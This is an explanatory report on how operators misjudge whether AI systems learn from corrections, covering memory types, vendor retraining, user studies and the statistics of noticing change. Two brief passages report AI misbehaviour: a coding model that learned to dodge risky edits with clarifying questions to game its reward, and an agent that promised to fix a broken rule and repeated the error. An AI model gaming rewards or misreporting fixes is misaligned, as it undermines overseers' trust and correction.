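# Operators' Mistaken Beliefs About AI Learning and Their Effect on Oversight

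## Mental models, oversight and the ways a deployed AI system can change

Organisations use AI systems for office work such as reading invoices, answering customers and writing software, and they usually keep a person in charge of the results. An *operator* is someone who runs or supervises such a system at work and can check, correct or stop it. A *deployer* is the organisation that puts the system to use and employs or directs its operators. Operators have to judge whether the system learns. Some wrongly expect a fixed model to improve because they corrected it. Others still assume a system is the same after its vendor has changed the model inside it.

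An operator uses a *mental model*, a working idea of what a system does and how, to predict its behaviour. In *From Use to Oversight*, a study of AI writing assistants, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) divide mental models into two kinds. A *functional* model is knowledge of how to use a system, and a *structural* model also includes knowledge of how it works. They give the example of adaptive cruise control, where drivers who understand the operating logic are better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who know only the controls.

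A belief about learning is structural, but people rarely get it from a technical description. They piece together a *folk theory* from experience, hearsay and analogy, an informal explanation that guides how they use the technology. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that "folk" describes the manner of explaining, not the speaker's expertise. Engineers hold folk theories too. A folk theory typically takes something true about a system and treats it as an explanation of the whole system.

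Oversight, in the sense that Rismani and colleagues connect with the EU's AI Act, is the ability to notice, question and intervene when a system's output may be inappropriate or harmful. An operator's beliefs about how the system learns affect several of her daily oversight decisions, including how often she checks its output. Rechecking an item wastes her time if yesterday's correction was permanent, but she needs to do it every morning if the correction lapsed when she closed the window. She is also more likely to delegate harder cases if the system seems to be improving. Her beliefs affect whether she corrects an error with a remark in the chat, a change to a file of standing instructions, or a request to the vendor. If she thinks the system has already learned from the error, she has little reason to report it.

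### Where a system keeps information

Most of these systems are built around a large language model. Training on a huge body of text sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it produces. In use, the model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the cycle, without changing the weights.

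Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory in a product built on such a model. *Parametric memory* is what the weights encode, a lossy and biased compression of the training data. *Contextual memory* is the *context*, the text the model can read while it produces an answer, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the software has fetched. The maximum length of this text is the context window. *External memory* is stored outside the model, in logs, user profiles and document stores, and it affects an answer only when software copies some of it into the context. Lin thinks confusion about whether chatbots remember and learn comes from failing to distinguish these three. The popular picture of a diary that grows with every conversation is wrong, and so is the opposite picture, in which every reply starts from nothing.

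Each kind of memory changes on its own schedule, which gives five cases.

| Case | What the system keeps | For whom | How soon it has an effect | What erases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | The results of training, and nothing from use | Everyone on that version | Never, through use | Nothing short of a new version |
| Adaptation to context | The text of the current session | That session | From the next answer | A new session, or the loss of older text when the window fills |
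| Stored memory and instruction files | Notes, summaries, rules, scripts | Anyone whose sessions load them | Usually from the next session | Deleting, overwriting or switching off the store |
| Periodic retraining or replacement | Whatever the vendor chose to train on | Every customer on the new version | Typically months | A later version |
| Frequent retraining on user data | A small shift in the weights, drawn from many users | Everyone on the updated version | Hours | Later updates, or a return to an earlier version |

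One invented example illustrates all of them. An accounts department uses an agent, a model connected to software that lets it use tools to carry out tasks, to enter suppliers' invoices. On Monday the agent finds the tax code "R" on a supplier's invoice and books it as "reduced rate". This supplier uses "R" to mean "reverse charge", an arrangement in which the buyer accounts for the tax. The operator types in the correction. On Tuesday another invoice arrives from the same supplier, and either she or a colleague may be on duty.

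### Fixed weights

The programmer Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, compared a language model to a stateless function, code that turns an input into an output and retains nothing afterwards. Willison quoted Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, as saying that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same static model file, which never changes once loaded. A model could stay the same for months or even years. Willison had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to train a better bot, to no effect. Willison's description of the model itself still broadly holds, and *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* likewise treats language models as "mostly static artifacts" once deployed.

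If the invoice agent is only a fixed model, and each day begins with a new session, then Monday's correction has no effect on Tuesday. The operator and her colleague are equally likely to see the agent misread "R". The agent may still read it correctly on Tuesday by chance, because software commonly samples at random from the model's distribution over possible next tokens. One correct reading after a correction looks like learning, so Lin's distinction between what a model has learned and the particular sample a user sees matters here.

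### Adaptation within one session

The agent may well get the tax code right for the rest of Monday, because the correction is now part of the context the model uses to produce each later answer. Researchers call this in-context learning. It takes effect immediately but lasts only for the session. Opening a new chat clears the correction. A very long chat can also lose it, because the earliest text falls out of the context window. Many agent products now replace older text with a summary before that happens, and if the summary omits the tax code, the correction is lost even though the session is still open.

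The result on Tuesday therefore depends on whether anyone closed the session, which few people would think to ask. If the session ran overnight and the correction is still in the context, the operator will probably see the right code. A colleague will benefit from the correction if she uses the same session, but not if she opens her own.

Such sessions are now common enough for researchers to test them. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 40 tasks in a single session and compared the results with the same tasks done from a fresh start. The tasks came from two benchmarks: GAIA2, which covers personal-assistant work with simulated email, calendars and contacts, and SWE-Bench Pro, which covers software repairs. Two of the three leading models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored about as well as they did from a fresh start, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage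 points on average. All three produced 20 to 60 per cent less output, and on the software tasks they inspected fewer files before their first edit. On GAIA2 the drop in effort began with the second task.

Some of that saving came from useful knowledge of the surroundings, and some from unchecked assumptions. In one sequence, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on disk, and later tasks reused it with the same limit. Across 1,574 runs, agents with fixed-limit scripts succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time, against 86.7 per cent for those whose scripts checked that they had retrieved every record. That comparison is observational, so the scripts may not account for the whole gap. A similar error could occur with the tax code if an agent that has read "R means reverse charge" applies the rule to the next supplier, who uses "R" for reduced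 rate.

A larger context window did not solve the problem. When Froger and colleagues let the software sessions retain up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, all three models fell below their fresh-start scores, by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. GPT-5.4 also became less consistent on the software tasks with the ordinary window. Its average success rate barely changed, but the share of tasks it solved on all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. An operator who sees a persistent agent handle an invoice correctly once therefore has less reason to expect it to do so again than the average would suggest.

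### Stored memory and instruction files

Many products save information outside the model and put it back into the context later. AAIF's *Agent memory* lists several things that developers call memory, including conversation history, a file of instructions for a code repository, a searchable collection of documents and a store that several agents share. These kinds of memory fail in different ways, and the practical difference for an operator is usually which other people's sessions read the same store.

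ChatGPT has had several forms of memory, none of which changed the model's weights. In the version Willison described in 2024, the chatbot could write short notes about a user, such as a name or a preference, which the software added to the context of later conversations. The user could read and delete these notes. In April 2025 OpenAI added a second mechanism for paying customers. Willison (2025) explained in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* that the software now kept a detailed summary of a user's past chats and inserted it at the start of each new one. He noticed when he asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume and the picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay, the town where he lives, which he had not mentioned in the request. Users could switch the feature off, or archive a conversation to keep it out of the summary. In August 2025 OpenAI added memory confined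 to a single project.

In the invoice case, suppose the agent's software saves a note about the supplier's code on Monday. When the operator starts a new session on Tuesday, the software loads the note and the agent will probably book the invoice correctly. The note won't help her colleague if it is tied to the operator's account, but a line in the department's shared instruction file would help them both. Deleting the original conversation may not delete a summary that the software has already made from it.

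An agent can get better at its job without a new model, as Wang (2026) writes in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, so a product with fixed weights can still improve. What the agent stores can also make it worse. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's effective state keeps changing even when its weights are frozen, because it compresses its history, draws on a growing store, revises facts and undergoes routine maintenance. An agent's reliability on its first day is therefore a poor guide to its reliability some months later.

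### How far stored memory helps on later tasks

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of when memory helps an agent. Its evaluation framework uses two kinds of task sequence. Compositional sequences are designed so that agents can reuse partial solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier tasks. In naive sequences, earlier work may or may not be useful. The researchers ran agents with different memory designs on coding, research and language-reasoning tasks, without changing the weights. On the compositional sequences, the designs differed clearly in how well they let agents take up new experience. On the naive sequences and on held-out test tasks, memory often brought only limited gains and sometimes lowered performance.

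Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, put a figure on the gain. They scored each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once without, and expressed the difference as a share of the room for improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25 per cent. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history left in the context, gained 25.4 per cent across six kinds of work, from database queries to sales forecasts. Most of the dedicated memory systems did worse, although one, Mem0, matched the plain history on gain when both used GPT-5.4. Asawa and colleagues also changed some environments partway through. In the database task, table names and formats changed after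 the halfway point, and agents often kept relying on incorrect early assumptions even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Similarly, if a supplier revised its tax codes in July, an agent could go wrong by relying on a note written in January.

Other results are more favourable to memory. In *SCLATE* (2026), every memory set-up beat the same software without memory, for all ten models, though adding a separate memory system to the built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), a paper on agents for business use, reports improvements over the baseline in all 18 comparisons on one set of tasks, with far fewer calls to the agent. These findings are compatible with AgentCL if the benefit of memory depends on how much later tasks have in common with earlier ones. Invoices from the same suppliers have a lot in common, so a saved note about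 a tax code may well help with later invoices.

A stored note can cause errors when an agent applies it too broadly. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found that when an agent used a single memory for all tasks, an instruction learned from one family of code repairs could harm its performance on another. Storing instructions by task family raised average performance by 0.063 over the shared memory (for scale, scores in an otherwise identical comparison rose from 0.713 to 0.816). It raised performance by only 0.055 over an agent that never updated its memory, so the agent with the shared memory did slightly worse than the one that learned nothing. Similarly, if an accounts department's agent stores the note "R means reverse charge" without the supplier's name, it could wrongly apply that rule to other suppliers.

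### Periodic retraining or replacement by the vendor

Vendors do change weights, by training a model further or replacing it, and an operator's correction can in principle reach the weights this way. For that to happen, the product has to log the conversation, the vendor's terms have to allow its use in training, and someone has to select it. The new version then reaches customers months later. Willison noted in 2024 that many providers' terms allowed them to use customers' activity to improve models, often by default, while OpenAI promised not to train on content that developers submitted through its API. Willison also doubted that vendors trained on raw conversations wholesale, because so much of that text is low-quality or private. A logged correction is a record in external memory, and the model has not learned from it unless the vendor trains on it, which may never happen.

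The more immediate effect of a new version is a change in behaviour that the operator did not cause. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its model Composer 2.5 from the same open-source starting point as Composer 2, but further training changed how well the model sustained long tasks, how it communicated and how much effort it put in. According to Lin, further training can improve a model in one respect and make it worse in another because it adjusts the same weights that hold the model's existing knowledge and skills.

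On Tuesday, the invoice agent will normally behave as it would if its weights were fixed. If the vendor switches models on Monday night, both people get the new one. The new model may read "R" correctly, and it may also misread a date format that the old model handled, but the operator's correction would have caused neither change. Notes and instruction files will generally survive the switch, but the new model may follow them more or less closely than the old one did.

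### Frequent retraining on user data

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write that in-context learning and memory features are already widely used, while modifying weights after deployment is still being researched. At least one company already does a version of this in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by four Cursor employees, describes how the company retrains its coding model on user behaviour and ships a new version as often as every five hours.

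Each cycle begins with software in the editor that records how people respond to the model's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts them into rewards, which are numerical scores for good and bad outcomes. It then adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, a method known as reinforcement learning. Before release, the company tests the new version for serious regressions. In live comparisons with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These are the company's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error.

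A system of this kind does learn from use, but hardly in the way a user who corrects it would imagine. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy and that progress takes large batches of data. One user's objection is a tiny part of a batch, and it pushes the model towards or away from a kind of behaviour. The model may not learn the fact in the objection in any usable form. Training can also encourage behaviour nobody wanted. At one stage Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through its monitoring and changed the reward.

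If the invoice agent's vendor worked like this, up to three new versions could go live between Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning. The operator and her colleague would both be using the latest. Neither could expect it to interpret one supplier's "R" correctly, since the correction entered training as a faint sign of dissatisfaction among billions of tokens. The agent's general behaviour might have shifted a little overnight, equally for both of them. Cursor has said it is exploring models tailored to particular organisations, and a department's own corrections would presumably count for more in those. Even with such frequent updates, Lin's description of the weights as fixed during use remains true of any single answer, because the weights change only between versions, which are hours apart.

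### Several answers for one product

Real products combine these cases. Suppose the department's agent runs on a model that the vendor replaces twice a year, starts a new session every morning and saves notes to each user's own account. On Tuesday it books the supplier's invoice correctly for the operator, who concludes that it learns, and wrongly for her colleague, who concludes that it does not. Each is right about her own notes, but neither has learned anything about the model, whose weights have not changed since Monday. When the vendor brings in the next model, the weights will change while the notes stay the same, unless someone adds to them. Lin advises asking where the product stores information, how it reuses it and under what policy, instead of whether the model remembers. In this department, the operator would learn from the answer that she should use the shared instruction file,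 where a line giving the supplier's name and the meaning of its code would also help her colleague.

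## What people believe about how AI systems learn

Researchers have rarely asked real operators whether they think their AI systems learn. They have most directly measured *belief in on-the-job learning*, the belief that a system gets better at its work through use or correction, whether or not it does. They measured it in crowdworkers who spent about twenty minutes with a program that sorted emails about sport.

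### Expecting a fixed model to improve

For *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) recruited 180 people for each of two online experiments through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants imagined having to sort their boss's email and judging whether a machine-learning model would be worth using. The model, a simple program called a naive Bayes classifier, labelled each message "hockey" or "baseball" according to how often its words had appeared under each label in the training examples. For the first experiment, the researchers trained the model on only 16 emails, and it labelled 76.5 per cent of a test set correctly. Every participant saw the same 20 emails, of which the model mislabelled five.

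For half the participants, the software explained each prediction by highlighting the three words that had influenced the model most. The researchers also varied the feedback people could give the model. One group could give none. Another confirmed or corrected each label, which the researchers call instance-level feedback. A third group gave feature-level feedback, naming the three words they thought most useful for classifying the email and the label those words should count towards. Combining the two explanation conditions with the three feedback conditions produced six groups of about 30 people.

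The model did not change while participants were using it, but the researchers told everyone who gave feedback that it would be updated with their feedback after the twentieth email. If those participants expected it to improve, they were only believing what they had been told. They were also right that their feedback was useful, because when the researchers applied it after the study, average accuracy rose to 83.6 per cent with the corrected labels and 86.2 per cent with the suggested words. The clear evidence of a misconception therefore comes from the participants who gave no feedback, because nobody had told them the model would be updated.

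After the 20 emails, participants rated how well the model would do on another set of emails, on a seven-point scale from much worse to much better. They also predicted how it would label a few emails, including one of the original 20 that it had mislabelled. The researchers analysed 178 people's answers.

| | Gave no feedback | Confirmed or corrected labels | Suggested words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected better results on new emails | 47% | 59% | 76% |
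| Expected a past error to come out right (no explanations) | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| Expected a past error to come out right (with explanations) | 43% | 86% | 73% |

Nearly half of the 60 people who had taught the model nothing expected it to do better on new emails, and 53 per cent expected it to correctly label an email it had previously mislabelled. The second figure probably overstates this belief. A participant might have forgotten how the model had labelled that email, or might have predicted the correct label because the model was usually right. Only 4 of 712 predictions were that the model would now mislabel an email it had labelled correctly, or one like it.

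The reasons people wrote down are a stricter test. Of the 60, 17 (28 per cent) expected the model to learn from its mistakes or described a similar misconception. One thought it would "take what it did wrong, learn from it" and do better. Only 13 per cent pointed out that the model had nothing to learn from. Participants also gave reasons such as the model's quality or the lack of any sign of improvement, so not all of the other 87 per cent held the misconception. A cautious estimate is that between a quarter and a half of the people who gave no feedback thought the model would learn anyway.

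Their expectation was false but not absurd, since they knew only that this was a machine-learning model, and some such models do keep training. Every participant, including those who gave no feedback, also entered the correct label for each email so that the researchers could check that people could tell the sports apart. The instructions made clear that these answers went to the researchers and not to the model, but some people may have assumed that the model received them too. That would be a mistake about what information the system receives, which is slightly different from thinking that a system improves by itself. Operators could easily make the same mistake at work. An operator who fills in a "reason for change" box beside a corrected invoice could reasonably suppose that a person or the system uses the answer.

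Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected explanations to encourage people to believe that a model would learn from its mistakes, because people expect this of a person who can explain a mistake. Explanations had no such effect in either experiment. In the first, among people who gave no feedback, those who saw explanations were less likely to expect the model to get right what it had previously got wrong, but the difference was six people between two groups of 30 and could easily be chance. People who suggested words expected more improvement than those who gave no feedback, but correcting labels did not reliably raise expectations.

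The second experiment repeated the first with 180 new participants and a better model, trained on 200 emails. The model labelled 94.4 per cent of the test set correctly and made two mistakes in the 20 emails. People still expected it to improve, with an average rating of 5.0 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for the weaker model. As in the first experiment, those who suggested words expected the most improvement, but applying their suggestions afterwards raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. Explanations made people feel that they understood the model better but did not change how much they expected it to improve. An operator who feels she understands how a system reaches its answers may therefore still be wrong about whether it learns.

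About a fifth of participants in each experiment described the model as learning by itself. One participant who had given no feedback wrote that such systems "just get better at what they do the more they do them". A few doubted that feedback would help. One participant who could only correct labels warned that "simply telling it that it was wrong may make it less accurate", because the model would not know how it had made its mistake. Research on reliance has also found that some people believe algorithms cannot learn from mistakes at all.

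These participants differed from operators in ways that could push the result in either direction. Of the 180 people recruited for the first experiment, 132 had little or no knowledge of machine learning, and none called themselves experts. They had never used the model before and would never use it again. An operator who has seen the same error recur for six months has evidence against self-correction that no crowdworker could have had. But she may also have seen her agent remember something, which the email classifier never did.

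### How the public thinks AI learned to write

More recently, in August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled a much larger group on a different question, weighting their sample of 2,301 American adults to represent the country. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that reanalysed the public dataset, reports that only 39 per cent chose the best account of how AI systems learn to write, which is that they read huge amounts of text. Another 33 per cent thought programmers had written rules for writing, and 23 per cent thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

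The 61 per cent who answered incorrectly misunderstood how developers build a model, but their answers don't show whether they expect it to improve when someone corrects it. A person could know that a chatbot learned from books and websites but wrongly believe that it keeps learning from every conversation. Someone who thinks that programmers wrote the rules may expect nothing to change until a programmer rewrites them. That expectation is nearly right for a model with fixed weights, though the reasoning behind it is wrong.

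Respondents also chose a description of what an AI system does when it answers a prompt. Only 28 per cent said that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned, while 45 per cent said that it looks up the exact answer in a database. People who hold the database view might expect a correction to a chatbot to last, as an amendment to a record would, but the survey did not cover corrections.

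Frequent users were more likely than non-users to know that AI learns from text, but only 27 per cent of regular users knew that it predicts words, about the same as everyone else. Regular use doesn't seem to teach people how a chatbot produces its answers.

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study how lay people form folk theories of chatbots. Participants formed their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. These theories then shaped how they interacted with the chatbots. Engineers use "machine learning" to mean the way they make a model, but someone outside the field could naturally take it to mean that the machine is still learning.

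### What users think a chatbot remembers

Interviews about memory are more relevant to the questions operators face because they concern what a product keeps from one conversation to the next. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, using ChatGPT's memory feature as the main example. The participants were 19 to 27 years old and mostly students, and their ideas fell into four groups.

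Some people thought memory lasted only as long as a conversation. One said it "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". That is correct for a chatbot without stored memory or with it switched off, but wrong for ChatGPT with memory on. People who held this view sometimes opened a new chat to clear a faulty instruction. If the software had already saved the instruction as a note, it could reappear in the new chat.

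Others thought the memory feature worked by training the model further. One participant imagined the company collecting new information and "conducting further training" on it. Another wondered whether the company also trained the model on old chats, and worried about what would happen to personal data. They were wrong about the memory feature, which does not change the model's weights, but the worry about data was reasonable because many vendors' terms allow training on conversations. The mistake would matter more to an operator who expected a correction she gave the system to reach her colleagues.

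A third set of participants, often people with some technical background, came nearer to how these products work. They described software that accumulates or summarises the earlier text, and one participant with a background in software engineering suggested that the system extracts the important points and puts them in a separate memory. Many participants, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature, admitted that they didn't know. Zhang, Ma and colleagues do not count how many people held each view, and 18 interviews could not show how common each one is among users generally.

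Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds for *AI Never Forgets*. Participants saw ChatGPT's memory as unforgetting, detailed, accurate and free of emotion compared with human memory. Most were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what it had remembered about them. Believing that a chatbot never forgets is as risky for an operator as believing that it always does, because an operator who trusts the system to have kept a detail has no reason to repeat it, even if a summary has left it out.

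Children are unsure in the same ways. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils played a game where they had to work out which player was a bot. One wondered afterwards, "Does it improve in between games?" Another had assumed it would not remember the previous day and was surprised that it did.

Asking people in an interview how a chatbot's memory works may prompt them to invent a theory on the spot, a problem that chat logs avoid. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 conversations containing Python code, looking for requests that made sense only if the chatbot had an ability it lacked. The conversations came from a free, public chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. It had no accounts, no web access and no memory between sessions. A language model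 screened the logs for likely cases, which the researchers then reviewed by hand.

They found 450 conversations with at least one apparent misconception. In 221 of these, the user seemed to expect the chatbot to read a web page. Only eight users relied on the chatbot remembering an earlier session, and only six assumed it knew about software released after its training, for example by asking it to update code for the latest version of a library. One user came back to "code that you and i were working on earlier" and grew impatient when the chatbot had no record of it. Another said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics. The chatbot asked whether they would like to continue, without indicating that the earlier conversation was gone.

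Counts as low as six and eight suggest that few people openly relied on this chatbot to remember or to keep up to date, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people believed that it learned. Asking for a summary of a web page exposes the misconception, whereas a user can believe that her corrections will make the chatbot better next month without typing anything unusual. People on an anonymous page with no login also had less reason to expect memory than an employee with a company account has today.

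### Noticing a change and misplacing it

A user can correctly notice that a chatbot has adapted to her but be mistaken about what changed. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI companions, chatbots whose main purpose is a continuing social or emotional relationship with the user. The paper distinguishes *constitutive* change, which alters whatever does the processing (the nervous system in a person, the weights in a model), from *configurative* change, which edits something outside it, such as a memory file or the document that gives a companion its name and personality.

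Suppose an AI companion starts asking a user about her sister, whom she mentioned last week. Its behaviour has changed because the software has loaded a note about her sister. On Fabes and colleagues' account, this change is configurative, and the user would be mistaken to see it as constitutive, as though the relationship had altered the companion in the way that it has altered her. That mistake may lead her to conclude that the companion cares about her.

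The argument is conceptual, and Fabes and colleagues acknowledge that little research has tested it directly. They offer a thought experiment in which a user talks to a companion for a long time, then opens a session with a second one that has the same weights, name and personality but none of the shared history. They predict that the user would feel she had two different companions. She probably would, but so would someone who understood that the history was in a file, because the second companion would have no information about her. To find out whether users are mistaken about where the change happened, researchers would have to ask them where they think the difference lies, or what they think would happen if someone deleted the file.

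The distinction is useful at work even where nobody has feelings for the software. An operator who credits the model rather than a saved note for her invoice agent's improvement will expect the improvement to survive if someone clears the notes. But the distinction depends on how current products work. Fabes and colleagues point out that a developer can train a small set of extra weights for a single user, though products rarely do this.

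### Clinicians, drivers and developers

The crowdworkers and most of the interviewees above were not responsible for a system's results at work. Studies of people with that responsibility have usually been about trust or what the system can do, and they cover beliefs about learning only in passing.

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at an American community hospital in 2018 and 2019 who used a machine-learning system that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The system calculated a risk score from patterns it had learned in patients' records. None of the 20 fully understood the machine learning behind it, and most could not explain how its logic differed from that of the rule-based alert it had replaced. Some assumed that it, too, simply checked whether measurements had crossed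 fixed thresholds.

The same clinicians valued the system's ability to learn from past interactions. Henry and colleagues mention this only briefly, and it may not have been a misconception, since they describe the system as learning from clinicians' behaviour over time. The developers had also responded to clinicians' early feedback by making the system wait for signs of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. A clinician who believed that feedback had changed the system would have been right, although the developers made that change. The study examined how clinicians saw the system's role and came to trust it, so it does not establish how many of them knew what the system learned from or when it learned.

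Drivers also supervise automation, but the research on them is even less helpful here. Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, lent a Tesla to ten commuters for a working week, after two training sessions, and interviewed nine of them. Eight knew not to use the driver-assistance features on ice, but only two knew that none of the features could respond to roundabouts, intersections and red lights. The interviewers asked what the car would do in various situations, most of which the drivers had not encountered that week. They did not ask whether the car would handle a situation better after a driver had taken over from it, which would be like asking whether an invoice agent improves after someone corrects it.

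Software developers are the best-studied group of people who supervise agents. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents on several projects, and went through their conversation logs and instruction files with them. Eleven could not tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular stored instruction. Seven had asked the agent to repeat what it remembered, but this gave them only the agent's own account. One had pointed out a broken rule, and the agent apologized and promised to fix it, then made the same mistake again. These developers mostly lacked a way to find out whether their agents had learned, rather than being convinced that they had.

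Zhang, Li and colleagues then ran an experiment with 132 people who had used at least one AI coding assistant, recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Each built parts of two web applications with a coding agent over four sessions. One group's agent wrote its own memory automatically, another group shared a text file of notes with the agent, and the third used a new tool for managing memory. After each session, participants rated how completely they thought the agent remembered each item in its memory. They also said whether they thought the item applied to that session, the whole project or all their work.

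The automatic-memory group averaged 87.1 per cent accuracy in judging what the agent had stored. The shared-file group averaged 76.2 per cent, even though they could open the file and read everything in it. Judging where an item applied was harder, and the automatic-memory group got this right only 70.5 per cent of the time. An operator needs that second judgement to know whether a correction made in one project will still hold in another.

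Every item on the questionnaire was in the agent's memory, so participants could lose points only for thinking that the agent had retained less than it had. Someone who wrongly believed that the agent had learned something not on the list would have lost no points. The experiment therefore can't show how common this kind of overestimate is among people who use coding agents, although it is the mistake that would lead an operator to stop checking for an error she had already corrected.

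Another measure could have detected overestimates. Participants rated how much each remembered item had affected the finished code, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a language model that examined the code. With automatic memory or a shared file, participants were off by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but they guessed too high about as often as too low. This is some evidence against the idea that people who work with agents generally overestimate the effect of what they tell them. The evidence comes from a single working session of about two hours, in which participants had just seen the agent produce the code, so it doesn't show what they would expect of the agent a month later.

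Zhang, Li and colleagues also had nine developers use the new memory tool on their own projects for a week. One felt that the agent had become better at following their requirements and personal habits. This belief that the agent was learning on the job may well have been correct, because the tool was saving notes that the developer had approved, but nobody checked it against the agent's performance.

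There appears to be no comparable study of office staff, such as those in an accounts department, who supervise agents. Applying the crowdworkers' results to them means guessing the effects of two differences. Office staff see the same system for months, so they have many more chances to notice that a corrected error has returned. But unlike the email classifier, the products they use keep some of what they type, and a correction that works for the rest of one session can make it harder to see that it won't carry over to the next.

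## Why operators misjudge whether a system is changing

Much of what an operator sees over months of using the same agent is weak evidence of whether it is changing. An agent that is usually right will usually be right after a correction, even if it cannot learn, so the operator can mistake its ordinary accuracy for learning. She can also miss a real change if the agent makes the same number of errors as before but on different cases.

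### How a fixed agent can seem to learn

Suppose an invoice agent gets 10 per cent of invoices wrong and nothing the operator types changes that rate. After she corrects an error, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of booking the next invoice correctly, the same as if she had typed nothing. Since she makes corrections only after errors, they will usually seem to work. Statisticians call this tendency for an ordinary result to follow an unusually bad one regression towards the mean.

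To judge whether the agent has learned, she can compare two possibilities. Either it learned from the correction and now gets 2 per cent of invoices wrong, or it is still fixed at 10 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the odds in favour of learning:

odds after = odds before × (0.98 / 0.90)^(number right) × (0.02 / 0.10)^(number wrong)

Each correct invoice multiplies the odds by only 1.09, because both kinds of agent would probably have got it right. The table shows the result for an operator who starts with even odds and then sees only correct invoices.

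| Correct invoices in a row | Chance of this run if the agent is fixed | Chance if it has learned | Odds in favour of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 1.09 to 1 |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 20 | 12% | 67% | 5.5 to 1 |
| 36 | 2% | 48% | 21 to 1 |

Ten correct invoices in a row favour learning by only about 2.3 to 1, though most people would see them as solid proof. It takes 36 in a row to pass 20 to 1. A single error divides the odds by five, and the operator then needs 19 more correct invoices to make up for it. Even an agent that has learned is slightly more likely than not to make an error in 36 invoices, so reaching 20 to 1 would take about 60 invoices on average.

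Smaller improvements are much harder to notice. If the error rate fell from 10 per cent to 8, she would need 137 correct invoices in a row to reach 20 to 1, and the improved agent would almost never produce such a run. One user is therefore unlikely to notice gains of two or three per cent, like those Cursor measured for its coding model across many users.

An operator's initial belief about whether the system is learning also affects her judgement. Many of the crowdworkers who sorted emails expected the model to improve before they had any evidence that it would. An operator who starts at odds of 4 to 1 in favour of learning passes 20 to 1 after 19 correct invoices, about half as many as a colleague who starts at even odds needs.

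The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and comparable. The tasks are independent if, once she knows the error rate, the result on one invoice tells her nothing more about the next. Ten near-identical invoices from one supplier are not independent, and may provide little more evidence than one. The tasks are comparable if the invoices after the correction are as difficult as those before it. An agent will look better in a week of simple invoices even if it hasn't changed.

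The calculation also treats errors as random, but some are much more regular. Suppose the agent had misread one supplier's tax code nine times out of ten. If it now reads the code correctly, that one result multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.10, or nearly ten, which is far more than ten ordinary invoices can do. An operator who wants to know whether a correction lasted should therefore try the same case again in a new session, because in the old one the agent still has her correction in its context.

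### Learning only from the answers one checks

The example so far assumes that the operator knows whether every invoice is right, but in practice she checks some and assumes the rest are fine. Suppose she relaxes after making a correction and starts to catch only half of the agent's errors. The error rate she sees will fall from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, although the agent has not improved.

An operator's choice of which answers to check can also mislead her, even if she reasons well about the ones she sees. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan analyse this problem mathematically, using the example of a doctor who decides with a machine's help whether patients need a biopsy. For each patient, the machine recommends for or against a biopsy, and the doctor forms her own opinion. She doesn't know whether the machine is better at this than she is, so she keeps a running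 estimate of the probability that it is.

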